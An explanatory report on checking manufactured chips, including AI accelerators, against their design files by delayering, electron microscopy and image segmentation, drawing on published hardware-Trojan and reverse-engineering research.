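# Checking a Fabricated Chip Against Its Design by Delayering and X-ray Imaging

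## What does it mean for a chip to match its design?

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors (microscopic electrical switches) and the metal wiring that joins them into a circuit. Most companies that design chips pay another company to make them, and the finished chip comes back as a sealed part whose outside shows almost nothing about the circuit inside. To check it, an analyst can strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which scans a surface with a beam of electrons and resolves features of a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) or less. The analyst can also image the chip with X-rays, which leaves it whole. The analyst then compares the images with the design file. A difference may be a speck of dust or something added on purpose.

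In the best-known public test, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) compared four chips with their design files. The chips came from manufacturing generations, or process nodes, named 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, are now made at nodes named 5 and 3 nanometres. Whether the methods work on these newer chips depends partly on the microscopes and partly on how people define a match.

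### From specification to silicon

A design team starts from a written specification and describes the circuit's behaviour in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Software turns that description into a netlist, the list of the circuit's logic gates and the connections between them. In *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) compare this step to compiling a program. Placement and routing follow. The designers fix the chip's outer dimensions, put a ring of input and output contacts around the edge and lay a grid over the core. The software places standard cells on the grid. These are ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each perform one logic function, and the same cell may recur thousands of times on one chip. The software then routes wires between the cells.

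The design process produces a layout file, usually in a format called GDSII. The file describes the shapes in each layer of the finished circuit as polygons. The design company sends it to the factory, or foundry, which uses it to make masks, the stencils for printing each layer's pattern onto a silicon wafer.

The foundry builds a chip from the bottom up, starting with the device layers, which contain the transistors. In these layers it also adds dopants, small amounts of other elements that set how each patch of silicon conducts. Above the transistors it stacks layers of metal wiring, connected by vertical plugs called vias. The lower metal layers have the finest wires and make short, dense connections (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016, *A2*), while the upper ones carry signals across the chip. Finally, the wafer is cut into many dies, each a single piece of silicon with one chip's circuits,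 ready for packaging.

Designers and foundries are usually different companies because foundries cost so much. Trippel and colleagues cite an estimate of 15 to 20 billion dollars for a leading-edge plant by 2020, more than most chip companies and many states can afford. According to Yang and colleagues, setting up a production line costs about 15 percent more with each new node. A foundry spreads these costs over many customers. Some design owners also hire an outside design house to produce the layout, as HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes.

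### The threat model

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. Trippel and colleagues divide it into a trigger, which sets it off, and a payload, which leaks information, alters the chip's internal state or disables the system. An attacker can add circuitry, remove it, or take out some logic to make room for something else. Public worry goes back at least to 2005, when an advisory board of the US Department of Defense warned about military reliance on chips made abroad. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues noted in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. Researchers have therefore mostly studied Trojans they built themselves, and nobody knows how closely these resemble what a real attacker would make.

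A Trojan could enter at almost any stage. The survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* distinguishes seven scenarios, including attacks by the in-house design team, by a vendor of ready-made circuit blocks, through the design software, at the factory, and during testing or distribution. Most published inspection tests address a much smaller problem, in which the design is trusted but manufacture and transport are not. Puschner and colleagues make this assumption, as do Trippel and colleagues. *EVHA* (2022), an overview of automated image inspection, also treats the layout file as trustworthy and places the attacker at the mask-making or fabrication stage.

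Inspection compares the chip with the layout file, so it would miss a Trojan already present in the file, because the Trojan would appear in both. If somebody tampered with the file on its way to the foundry, the altered chip would match the foundry's copy, and only a comparison with the designer's own copy would reveal the change.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that one person can carry out. The attacker intercepts the file transfer, breaks into the foundry's submission portal, or works at the foundry and has access to the files. They replace one standard cell with another from the same library, and the ordinary production line manufactures the altered design without anyone else's help. A dishonest process engineer could do more, and a wholly malicious foundry would have almost arbitrary control over the silicon,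 including its doping. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against an unrestricted attacker, so they study only cell substitution.

Even a whole foundry faces constraints when it alters a chip. Trippel and colleagues point out that it cannot enlarge the die, because the customer would notice. Rearranging existing circuitry could break the chip's timing and takes time from a production schedule that is usually about three months. It is easier to add circuitry in empty space in the layout, and imaging detects that kind of change most readily.

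### Three meanings of a match

People who say that a chip matches its design may mean that it has the same shapes and connections, the same materials and doping, or the same behaviour. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others.

A chip has the same shapes and connections as its design if every cell, wire and via in the layout is present in the silicon, in its place, with nothing added. Imaging tests this most directly, but an image may not contain enough information to settle it. Dorschel and colleagues studied SEM images taken from the underside of the four chips that Puschner's team had photographed. In all four cell libraries, they found pairs of cells that do different jobs but look the same in these images. Most were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. A sharper image, or one of another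 layer, might distinguish some of the pairs.

Doping is a harder case. Becker and colleagues showed that changing the dopants in a few transistors can alter what a logic gate does while leaving every metal and polysilicon layer (polysilicon forms the transistors' gates) exactly as designed. In their simplest example, an inverter gives the same output whatever its input. They then applied the idea to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. An outsider should have one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of guessing a number from that generator, but in the altered version somebody who knows about the change has one chance in 2<sup>n</sup>, where the attacker chooses n. The altered generator's output still passed its built-in self-test and the standard statistical tests for random numbers.

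Such a change requires the attacker to alter only one mask, according to *CRESS* (2026), a study that rates attack scenarios. SEM can reveal the change, at least on a small chip, although *CRESS* describes it as undetectable by SEM. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues stripped a small, purpose-built chip with circuits of this type down to the contact layer just above the transistors, and could tell all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon apart in SEM images. Differently doped regions look lighter or darker because the electron beam charges them differently. This took up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer needs. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) called detection possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large designs on modern nodes,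 and Dorschel and colleagues also expect dopant-sensitive imaging of an entire die to be costly.

The same behaviour means that the chip does what the design specifies for every input it could receive. If the shapes, connections and materials all match, the behaviour should match too, provided that the design was right to begin with. But matching behaviour does not show that the shapes, connections and materials match. In a second case from Becker and colleagues, a doping change to a protected encryption component opened a hidden side channel, which let an attacker work out the secret key from how much power the circuit drew. The outputs were still correct, so testing them would not have revealed the change.

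### Why electrical tests miss a dormant change

Every manufacturer tests its chips for manufacturing defects by feeding in signals and checking the outputs. Becker and colleagues explain that test designers choose inputs to exercise the gates in the design, so they don't choose any to exercise a Trojan's gates, which are not in the design.

Testing every possible input is impractical. Suppose that a Trojan activates only when one particular 64-bit number appears on a certain set of wires. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need nearly 300 years on average to find it. Yang and colleagues had a processor made with a trigger as small as a single gate. It stays inactive until a program produces a rare pattern of activity, and then it gives that program the privileges of the operating system. A varied set of ordinary benchmark programs did not activate it, but a program written for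 the purpose did so easily.

The attacker faces a trade-off between evading tests and evading inspection. An elaborate trigger hides well from tests but needs more circuitry, which an inspector may see. A doping change adds no circuitry, but Yang and colleagues argue that it cannot support an elaborate trigger and is therefore more exposed to testing. This seems right in general, though the altered random number generator still passed its tests. A built-in self-test, in which circuits on the chip check other circuits, catches only some possible errors, and an attacker at the foundry can alter the checking circuits as well.

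Other methods measure power consumption, timing or heat and compare them with those of a "golden chip", one that everybody agrees is clean. Becker and colleagues estimate that such measurements can detect Trojans down to three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. At the smaller of those sizes, changes to fewer than about five million transistors could go unnoticed in a chip of 50 billion. Botero, Wilson and colleagues, in *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering*, consider it prohibitively expensive to make a golden chip in a trusted factory, and its electrical profile would differ from that of chips made elsewhere. Much of the appeal of looking inside a chip is that the layout file gives the expected shapes, though not the expected power profile.

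### Checking a known layout and recovering an unknown circuit

Botero and colleagues use "reverse engineering" for any process that retrieves a chip's layout, netlist, stored contents or function by testing or physical inspection. This covers two quite different tasks. An analyst who has a trusted layout file already knows which cell should be at each position, and only has to check whether the image matches. Without the file, the analyst has to identify every cell, trace every wire through every layer, and reconstruct the netlist. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering and analysing netlists. People do this to find security flaws, to detect counterfeits, and sometimes to steal designs.

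Checking a chip against its design is easier for the company that commissioned it, which has the layout file. A customer or government inspector has a harder job unless the designer shares that file, which is among the designer's most valuable assets.

Inspection can also be destructive or non-destructive. Delayering, the removal of a chip's layers one at a time, ruins the chip, so it can be used only on a sample of chips. X-ray and infrared imaging could in principle check every chip and leave it usable. Dorschel and colleagues note that so far these techniques either need a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, or cannot resolve enough detail.

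Sampling matters because a foundry need not alter every chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) considers an attacker who uses a separate mask for a small part of a batch. If five chips in a batch of 100 carry the change and the buyer destroys three at random to inspect them, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is about 14 percent. Destroying ten raises it to about 42 percent. Both figures assume that the inspection never misses a change in a chip it examines. A clean result from a sample is evidence about the rest of the batch only to the extent that the buyer has reason to think all the chips came from the same masks.

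### Node names and transistor shapes

A chip's node name, such as "5 nanometre", does not give the width of its features, so it does not show what resolution an instrument needs to see them. According to EDACafe (2020), summarising an industry roadmap, the name in 1992 referred to half the pitch of the tightest metal layer, pitch being the distance from the centre of one wire to the centre of the next. That was then about the same as the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. Marketing pressure in the 1990s led companies to average the two figures, and some later used the gate length alone. Eventually the number stopped corresponding to any measurement. IEEE Spectrum's *experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* gives the example of "7-nanometer" transistors with gates 15 nanometres long.

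*The Node Is Nonsense* explains that engineers who want a physical measure of a process node use the metal pitch and the contacted gate pitch, which is the minimum distance from one transistor's gate to the next. At the 2 nanometre node, the contacted gate pitch is 48 nanometres and the metal pitch is 22, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, an article on a Belgian research centre's plans. These distances affect the resolution a microscope needs, although vias and the finer parts of a transistor can be smaller than either.

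The node's name doesn't determine the transistor's shape either. In a FinFET, the channel that carries the current is a raised fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel on all four sides. Samsung uses gate-all-around transistors at the node it calls 3 nanometre, while the Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses FinFETs at its own 3 nanometre node. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* assigns its first nanosheet transistors, a gate-all-around type, to the 2 nanometre node, which went into volume production in late 2025. An inspection method that works on one company's 3 nanometre chips may therefore need new reference images, and perhaps new preparation steps, for another's.

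## How is a chip taken apart and photographed?

To photograph every layer of a chip, an analyst removes material until the next layer is exposed, images it, and repeats the process. Imaging is the easier step because a scanning electron microscope (SEM) can resolve details much finer than a chip's wires. It is harder to remove a layer some tens of nanometres thick evenly across the die without damaging the layer beneath.

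Some inspections need only a small part of this process. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues looked for added or replaced standard cells, which sit at the bottom of the chip. They ground silicon off the back of their four chips with a computer-controlled mill, etched the rest away with choline hydroxide, an alkaline liquid, and photographed the exposed surface. This avoided removing any wiring but left it unchecked. Checking the wires and vias requires taking the whole chip apart.

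### From the package to the bare die

A package protects the die and connects it to a circuit board. Most packages are plastic, and Karadağ and colleagues found that analysts mainly use acid to remove plastic packages. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hardware Reverse Engineering* that the die survives the acid because a sealing layer, often silicon dioxide, protects its front, and its back has more silicon than it needs. When several dies share a metal lid, analysts can mill the lid off.

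Many chips now sit face down in their packages, an arrangement called flip-chip, so the back of the silicon faces outward. Analysts remove these packages with heat and mechanical force, according to *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (Dizon-Paradis, Varshney and colleagues, 2023). Analysts can also leave the die in its package and thin it from behind, as Principe, Asadizanjani and colleagues did with a 65 nanometre Opteron server processor in *Steps Toward Computational Guided Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits*.

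Before removing any layers, analysts often sacrifice one sample by cutting it from top to bottom. The cross-section shows what each layer is made of and how thick it is, so they can choose a removal method for each one. The layout file does not provide this information because it records flat shapes, not thicknesses or insulating materials.

### Removing the layers

Wet etching uses a liquid that dissolves one material and leaves its neighbours. In chemical-mechanical polishing, a machine presses the die against a rotating pad covered in fine abrasive. Dry etching uses a reactive gas or a plasma. Sandia's 2023 patent *Plasma-based method for delayering of circuits* covers two versions, one using a single gas that removes all materials at about the same rate and one alternating between two selective gases. In ion milling, a beam of charged atoms, usually argon or xenon, knocks atoms off the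 surface.

Each of these methods fails in some cases, so one chip may need several. In *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node*, Patel, Baur and colleagues (2021) delayered an entire module of a 45 nanometre chip, aiming to compare chips from untrusted foundries with their designs. The module was a serial peripheral interface, a small circuit through which chips exchange data. It measured about 500 by 100 micrometres and had 24 layers, 11 of them metal and the rest vias, contacts and transistors.

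The top layer was aluminium wiring more than 2 micrometres thick, which they easily ground flat with a diamond film. They polished the next six metal layers with a suspension of silica particles 50 nanometres wide. This wears away the insulator faster than the copper, which makes it easier to stop at the wires.

Lower down, the smallest wires were 70 to 100 nanometres wide, not much bigger than the particles, so a stray particle could cover or destroy a feature. The soft copper also smeared across the surface and joined wires that should have been separate, which could look like a short circuit or tampering in an SEM image. The team reduced the smearing by changing to a slurry with an additive that evens out the removal of copper and insulator.

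Ferric chloride dissolved the copper in most of the via layers. It hardly attacks the thin tantalum lining beneath each copper layer, so the reaction stops there and the vias show up as empty holes. This did not work for the lowest via layer, which is only 115 nanometres thick, because the holes barely stood out from the insulator and the tungsten contacts underneath showed through in the image.

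So they turned the chip over and fixed it face down in epoxy. They thinned the silicon to about 70 micrometres and removed the rest with xenon difluoride, a gas that etches silicon much faster than silicon dioxide. This chip happened to have a layer of oxide buried under its transistors, and the gas stopped there. They then milled with a xenon ion beam in steps of 10 to 15 minutes, removing about 50 nanometres each time and checking the surface in the SEM after each step. They prepared the polysilicon layer (65 nanometres thick) and the active silicon (80 nanometres) from the back as well.

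Milling from the back to the lowest vias destroys the transistors, so the team needed more than one copy of the chip to image every layer, and the finished stack combines images of several dies. If one of those dies had an altered layer, the team might have photographed that layer on a different die and missed the change. The choice of which dies to sample therefore matters within a single inspection as well as between batches.

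### Staying flat and stopping in time

Fyrbiak's team names flatness as a practical difficulty when the surface is large compared with its thickness. Suppose a die is 10 millimetres across and the layer to be removed is 65 nanometres thick, like the polysilicon in the 45 nanometre module. In proportion, this is like lifting one sheet of paper off a stack 15 metres wide without disturbing the next sheet. A tilt of less than 0.0004 degrees puts one side of the die a full layer deeper than the other. Kovač (2023), in the talk *Homogenous Delayering*, described this as a challenge at the physical and technical limits, since layers tens of nanometres thick have to stay even across several millimetres. Patel's team worked on a strip half a millimetre long, where the same tilt produces only a twentieth of the depth difference.

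The die is not flat. Principe's team mounted one that was 775 micrometres thick and bowed by 180 micrometres. By the time they had thinned it to 25 micrometres, the stresses had relaxed and the bow had shrunk to 125 micrometres. Their milling machine measured the surface as it went and followed the curve, because grinding the die to a level plane would have cut into the circuits at one point while leaving more than 100 micrometres of silicon at another.

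The silicon is still uneven after thinning. Dizon-Paradis and colleagues mapped one thinned Intel processor and found that the remaining silicon was between 3 and 6.5 micrometres thick. They proposed using the SEM to measure this thickness. Electrons go deeper into silicon at higher voltages, about 1 micrometre at 15 kilovolts and 4 at 30 in their simulation, so the voltage at which the circuit first becomes visible at a spot indicates how much silicon still covers it. They checked the method at one spot on another chip, where they estimated about 2 micrometres and a commercial instrument measured 2.2. They describe the results as a promising first step.

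Polishing removes more material at the leading edge, which leaves a dished surface with only a small usable area, and the operator has to keep stopping to inspect it, according to Douglass and Godin (2023) in *Whole-Chip Delayering for Failure Analysis and Quality Assurance*. They work for Denton Vacuum and argue for ion beams, so they are not neutral, but others report similar problems. According to *Novel Die Edge Delayering Methodology with Early Defined Lap Stop* (2025), a conference paper on advanced nodes, polishing often rounds off the die's corners, and the resulting slope can damage an area of interest near an edge. In *A New Delayering Application Workflow in Advanced 5nm Technology Device*, Kim, Tsao and colleagues (2021) replaced hand polishing with a gas-assisted ion beam on a 5 nanometre device, partly because stopping at the right layer had become so hard.

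Ion beams wear away copper and insulator at different speeds, and according to a guest column in the trade magazine *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* (2023), milling is uneven wherever the density of the wiring varies. A narrow beam is also slow. Douglass and Godin consider a focused ion beam impractical for a whole die and favour a beam 5 to 20 centimetres wide that covers the die at once. In *Rapid Chip Reverse Engineering Using Laser, FIB, and SEM* (2024), Maniscalco, Choi and colleagues remove most of the material with extremely short laser pulses and finish with the ion beam. They say the laser is orders of magnitude faster than conventional ion milling.

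Analysts must also judge when to stop removing material, which they call endpoint detection. The simplest way is to stop often and inspect the chip. An optical microscope helps because a thin insulating film changes colour with its thickness, although the microscope cannot resolve the small features.

A better way is to identify the atoms that come off. Douglass and Godin feed the debris from the ion beam into a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass. As the beam works down through the chip, the copper signal rises at each metal layer and falls between layers. In a chip with seven copper layers, the operator can set the machine to stop at the third rise, which marks the fifth metal layer from the bottom. This method also depends on the die staying flat, because the debris comes from the whole die and the peaks should blur if one side is milled faster than the other.

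Mistakes are usually permanent because a removed layer can't be put back. If the chip is polished at a slight tilt, parts of two or three layers show at once, and the part of the upper layer that was polished away is lost. Fyrbiak's team write that a single scratch from laboratory dust sometimes ruins a sample. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that a perfect result takes several samples of the same chip. A company that ordered thousands of chips can use up several, but someone who wants to check one particular chip has no spares.

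### Photographing a layer and joining the pictures

An SEM forms its image from electrons leaving the sample's surface. Some are backscattered electrons, which have bounced off atoms in the sample and kept much of their energy. They make metal stand out from insulator, so analysts prefer them for wiring. Others are secondary electrons, which the beam knocks out of the sample. By convention these leave with less than 50 electronvolts, as Vickers, Freeman and Leslie (2023) explain in *Voltage Contrast Within Electron Microscopy*. With so little energy, they can escape only from the top few nanometres, so they show fine surface relief and suit images of transistor gates.

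The beam voltage also has to be chosen carefully, because it affects how many layers appear in an image. Principe and colleagues saw roughly one layer at 5 kilovolts, while at 30 kilovolts about three layers overlapped. A low voltage gives a cleaner picture, but a high one can show where buried layers are before they are exposed. The best settings differ between microscopes, even for the same layer of the same chip.

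Each picture covers only a small tile of the surface. Principe's team took 49 pictures of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels to cover a 0.8 by 0.8 millimetre square of the Opteron, so each pixel was roughly 30 nanometres wide. Covering the whole 17 by 18 millimetre die at that scale would have taken about 23,000 pictures per layer. Pixels of that size are far too coarse for the newest chips, because they are wider than the metal pitch at the 2 nanometre node. Halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pictures, so imaging time becomes a problem for a large die.

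Software then joins each layer's slightly overlapping image tiles into a mosaic by shifting each tile until the overlaps match. If a tile is off by one wire spacing, a wire appears to connect to the wrong wire in the next tile, which looks like a rewired circuit. Small errors add up across a mosaic, so better programs adjust many tiles together. The program then stacks the mosaics, using anchor points that appear in neighbouring layers, so that each via meets the wires above and below it.

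A stitched image can still be distorted. When Puschner and colleagues laid their mosaics over the layout file, shifting, scaling and rotating them was not enough. The stitched image was slightly trapezoidal, so they also had to correct the perspective. They mirrored the images as well, since a chip seen from behind is reversed.

### A 10 nanometre chip, from the back

DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) work entirely from the back of 10 nanometre chips in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*. Much of this research came out of RAVEN, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency. Four of the paper's five authors work at Varioscale, which makes thinning machines.

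They first thin the silicon mechanically until less than 5 micrometres remain, and inspect the back in the SEM to map the doped regions. Xenon difluoride gas then removes the rest of the silicon. In Patel's chip, a buried layer of oxide stopped the gas, but here the gas stops at the shallow trench isolation, the oxide that fills the gaps between neighbouring transistors. Because the gas removes little oxide, it can make up for uneven thinning by clearing the remaining silicon in some places after it has reached the oxide in others.

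An argon beam with a spot about 200 micrometres wide then sweeps across the die. The team lets water vapour into the chamber, where it sticks to the surface and slows the milling of copper and oxide until the two wear away at about the same speed.

The team uses ultraviolet light to tell when to stop milling. Atoms that the beam knocks loose emit light at wavelengths that depend on the element, and separate detectors measure two of these wavelengths, 250 nanometres for silicon oxide and 325 for copper and tungsten. The oxide signal peaks while the beam removes the isolation layer, and then the metal signal rises as the lowest wiring appears. At this node that wiring, called metal 0, is dense tungsten, whose heavy atoms make it easy to stop on. The team images the layer with a multi-beam electron microscope, then mills to the next one.

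The published images are encouraging but cover a small area. A stitched image of metal 0 spans 64 by 50 micrometres and shows a large memory block with logic around it. Damage is easy to spot in memory because the same cell repeats. The team could make out individual vias, although the small features were difficult for the microscope to resolve, and metal 1 was clear enough to align with metal 0. On metal 2 the wires were intact but varied in brightness. The team thought this would make them difficult, if not impossible, for conventional algorithms to trace, but was more hopeful about machine learning.

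They also found that some patches milled more slowly than their surroundings, such as decoupling capacitors, which store charge to steady the power supply. Remnants of the transistor gates were still present over the capacitors when milling had exposed the via layer beyond them elsewhere. The team attributed this to charge building up in the capacitors and planned to cancel it with a flood of electrons. They conclude that the method can mill a full chip evenly to within nanometres. Their images support this for small areas of the three lowest metal layers, except in the slow-milling patches.

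The gas removes the fins of the FinFETs along with the bulk, because they are silicon too, and leaves only the isolation around them. After that step, nobody can check the number, shape or dopants of the fins on that sample, so an analyst has to finish studying the silicon before using the gas.

The fins can be preserved. Vickers and colleagues, who work for the microscope maker Thermo Fisher, show a commercial FinFET chip from a node below 10 nanometres, opened from the back down to the transistors, with the individual fins visible. One image is not enough to establish that this can be done evenly across a die. Another option is to stop thinning with 0.5 to 1.5 micrometres of silicon left and image the transistor layer through it, as Dizon-Paradis's team describe. This requires very even thinning, because the image depends heavily on the thickness of the remaining silicon.

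### What the back shows, and how to tell transistor types apart

An analyst who works from the back of the chip reaches the transistors and the finest wiring first, while the sample is most uniform, whereas working from the front reaches them last, after every layer above has added unevenness. Starting from the back therefore let Principe's team skip the usual polishing down to about the fifth metal layer.

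The back also gives a direct view of the doped silicon. A chip's p-type transistors sit in areas of n-doped silicon called n-wells, and its n-type transistors sit in p-type silicon. In the 5 kilovolt images from Principe's team, the p-doped areas were brighter than the n-doped ones. A map of the wells shows where each type of transistor is and helps identify the power and ground wiring deeper in the chip.

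The general name for such differences is voltage contrast. ZEISS, a microscope maker, explains the basic mechanism in a white paper. If more electrons leave an insulated structure than the beam delivers, the structure charges positively. It then pulls back some of its secondary electrons, so fewer reach the detector and it looks darker than a structure whose charge can drain away.

In a transistor, the dopants determine how easily the charge drains. Positive charge on a p-type contact in an n-well drains readily because the junction between the two conducts in that direction. On an n-type contact in p-type silicon, the junction blocks it. A gate sits on an insulator, so its charge cannot drain. The microscopy reference site GlobalSino shows this order in part of a memory chip, where p-type contacts in n-wells are brightest, n-type contacts in p-wells come next and gate contacts are dark.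 Failure analysts had long used this effect to find faults, and Sugawara and colleagues used it to detect the dopant-level circuits in their test chip.

Principe's team wrote that nobody had shown doping contrast on a chip stripped from the front. That may be true of imaging the doped regions themselves over a wide area, but Sugawara and colleagues detected the dopants at the contacts from the front.

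The thickness of the remaining silicon and of any oxide on its surface also affects the image. Le Roy and Thompson (2004), in *n-wells voltage contrast imaging with a Focused Ion Beam*, thinned chips from the back and first saw the n-wells when about 4.5 micrometres of silicon remained, which matched the depth of the wells. The wells looked dark at first, then turned bright as the researchers deposited an oxide film on the surface. The contrast reached 85 percent at 130 nanometres of oxide. Shade alone therefore does not identify a region's dopant, so an analyst needs a reference area on the same sample, prepared in the same way.

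A map of the wells would also miss the dopant changes that Becker's team described, since these can leave the wells as designed. To find such a change in a 10 nanometre chip, an analyst would have to examine the dopants in the fins or at their contacts, but the gas etch destroys the fins.

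## How are the images turned back into a circuit?

After stitching and stacking, the analyst has one large greyscale picture of each layer, aligned with the others. Software then segments the pictures, marking which pixels belong to a wire, a via or a transistor gate. It identifies the standard cells at the bottom of the stack, traces the metal connections between them, and writes the result as a netlist.

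An inspector with a trusted layout file can skip the netlist and compare the file with the marked shapes, or cell by cell with the images. If the inspector does extract a netlist, software can also test whether its logic matches that of the designer's netlist.

### Marking the shapes

According to Karadağ and colleagues, analysts once traced circuits by crawling over printed pictures, and later by using drawing software. Chips now have too many transistors for this to be practical. Wires usually look bright against a dark background, so the simplest program marks everything above a chosen brightness as metal. Other programs look for edges, or use the minimum width and spacing of the wires to rule out impossible shapes.

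*SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why turning the images back into a circuit is harder than it looks. Dust can hide a connection. On dense layers, noise or distortion can make two separate wires appear to touch. Wires also have different shapes on different layers of the same chip, and the microscope's settings change how they look, so a program tuned to one layer may fail on the next.

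The established method for identifying standard cells is template matching, in which software compares each part of the image with reference pictures of the cells and records which one fits. Without a cell library, someone has to build one from the images, by hand or by searching for repeated patterns. Template matching can't distinguish cells that look the same, such as the pairs Dorschel's team found. Some researchers instead mark the individual transistors and their connections, then work out which logic gate each group forms.

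Most recent work uses neural networks trained on example images with the wires already marked. Good examples are scarce because marking them is slow and chip companies rarely let anyone publish images of their products. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026) made artificial examples. Starting from 505 small images of a smart-card chip, they trained one network to generate new layouts and another to turn each layout into a realistic microscope image. A segmentation program trained on 5,000 of these artificial layout-image pairs did better on real images than the same program trained on 350 real pairs.

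A designer could train the program in-house and give an outside laboratory only the trained version. Lee and colleagues argue that even an attacker who extracted the training data would get layouts that don't match the real chip.

Their test is fairly easy, though. The correct answers came from another program, whose accuracy they put at 99 percent on metal, 94 percent on doped silicon and 86 percent on polysilicon. They also cut all 505 pictures from one larger image. The pictures' combined area is more than seven times that of the image, so they must overlap, and the program may have been tested on wiring much like the wiring in its training images.

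### Following the connections

Suppose the software has found an inverter and knows where its output is. A via there leads up to a strip of metal, which runs to another via and then a longer strip on the next layer. That strip eventually leads back down to the input of an AND gate. All the metal along this path is one electrical connection, called a net, and the software records in the netlist that the inverter drives the AND gate. It repeats this for every cell.

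Tracing the circuit depends on stacking the images accurately, since an error as large as the spacing between two wires would attach a via to the wrong wire.

Gehrmann and colleagues leave vias out of their study because they consider existing methods for finding them reliable. Those methods are accurate but still make some mistakes. *A Data Driven Approach for Automated Integrated Circuit Segmentation* (2022) reports a score of 99.05 percent for finding vias in images from industrial work, on a measure that counts both missed vias and false ones. That is roughly 19 mistakes for every 1,000 vias found correctly.

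### Wrong pixels and wrong connections

Researchers often score segmentation by counting pixels, which can be misleading. For example, a picture 1,000 pixels square might show two parallel wires running its full length, each 20 pixels wide, with a 20-pixel gap between them.

Suppose two programs trace the same two wires in an image. Program A draws both wires one pixel too thin along each edge. It gets 4,000 pixels wrong, but the wires are still whole and separate, so the circuit is correct. Program B draws the edges perfectly but adds a bridge 20 pixels long and 3 wide across the gap between them. It gets only 60 pixels wrong, but the bridge joins the two wires into one. If one wire carries the output of an inverter and the other the output of an AND gate, the netlist has both gates driving the same net, and everything downstream of them is wrong.

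A common pixel score is intersection over union, the area that the marked and true shapes share divided by the total area they cover. Program B scores higher than program A, 0.998 to 0.90, although only B got the circuit wrong.

Papers still report segmentation results as overlap scores. *DEEP-LENS* (Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay, 2026), for example, reports an intersection over union of 0.908 for its segmentation of one microprocessor's gate layer. That score could result from slightly ragged edges everywhere or from a smaller number of serious mistakes.

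The alternative is to count electrically significant differences (ESD), a measure that Bruno Trindade and others proposed in 2018. It counts four kinds of mistake:

- opens, where the program breaks a wire that is whole
- shorts, where it joins wires that are separate
- false positives, where it marks a wire that doesn't exist
- false negatives, where it misses a wire altogether

Gehrmann and colleagues divide the total by the number of metal lines to get an error rate. In their tests, the new program made 263 electrically significant errors and U-Net, an older, widely used network, made 1,618, although they classified similar shares of pixels correctly (97.2 and 96.6 percent).

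### SAMSEM

The new program, SAMSEM, adapts Segment Anything Model 2, which Meta built to pick out objects in everyday photographs and video. Without further training, Meta's model has an error rate of 75.6 percent on chip images. Gehrmann's team trained it on images of metal layers. Their full collection covers 48 metal layers from 14 chips, at nodes from about 200 nanometres down to 20. They know of no earlier study that used more than four chips.

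Microscope images are often 10,000 pixels across, but the model accepts only 1,024, and shrinking an image that much makes neighbouring wires merge. Cutting the image into small tiles avoids this, but on tiles that were nearly all metal or all insulator, the model marked wires that weren't there. So the team trained one copy of the model on whole images and another on tiles, and a simple set of rules chooses between their results for each tile. If both results are full of specks, the software flags the tile for a person to check.

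They also changed the training to penalise the program for getting the number and position of connected pieces wrong, as well as for mismatched pixels. On chips seen in training, this reduced the errors from 323 to 263. On unseen chips, it produced fewer shorts but more opens, and the total rose slightly, from 789 to 838.

For the main test, the team trained SAMSEM on images from seven chips. On other images of the same chips, it made 0.72 errors per 100 metal lines, compared with 4.44 for U-Net, the best of the earlier methods they could reproduce. On the other seven chips, which were not used in training, SAMSEM made 5.53 errors per 100 lines and U-Net made more than 40. The best earlier method on those chips, by Rothaug and others, made 22.25. That comparison isn't exact, because the Rothaug method learns without marked examples but needs images of the chips it will work on. The team therefore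 trained it on most of the images of those seven chips and tested it on the rest.

Some of the 263 errors counted against SAMSEM were not caused by the program. More than a third came from a single image in which the hand-checked answer was slightly misaligned with the picture. On the unseen chips, many of the errors came from sample preparation. Some vias had been removed by accident, some wires had worn away until only their outlines remained, and in one image the vias cast dark halos that the program mistook for gaps in the wire. The sample of unseen chips was also small, with only 66 images.

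The researchers produced the reference answers semi-automatically and checked them by hand. In rare cases, the person checking couldn't tell whether two lines were connected. Gehrmann and colleagues say that only the design files, which they didn't have, would settle such cases. A company checking its own chip has those files.

When the team trained a final version on 90 percent of the images from all 14 chips, the error rate on the rest was 0.62 percent. This is a large improvement on earlier work, but a layer with a million metal lines would still have about 6,200 errors at that rate, and about 55,000 at the rate for unseen chips. Most of these would show up as differences in a check against the design, and a person or a program would have to decide which differences were real.

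### How errors carry forward and how people repair them

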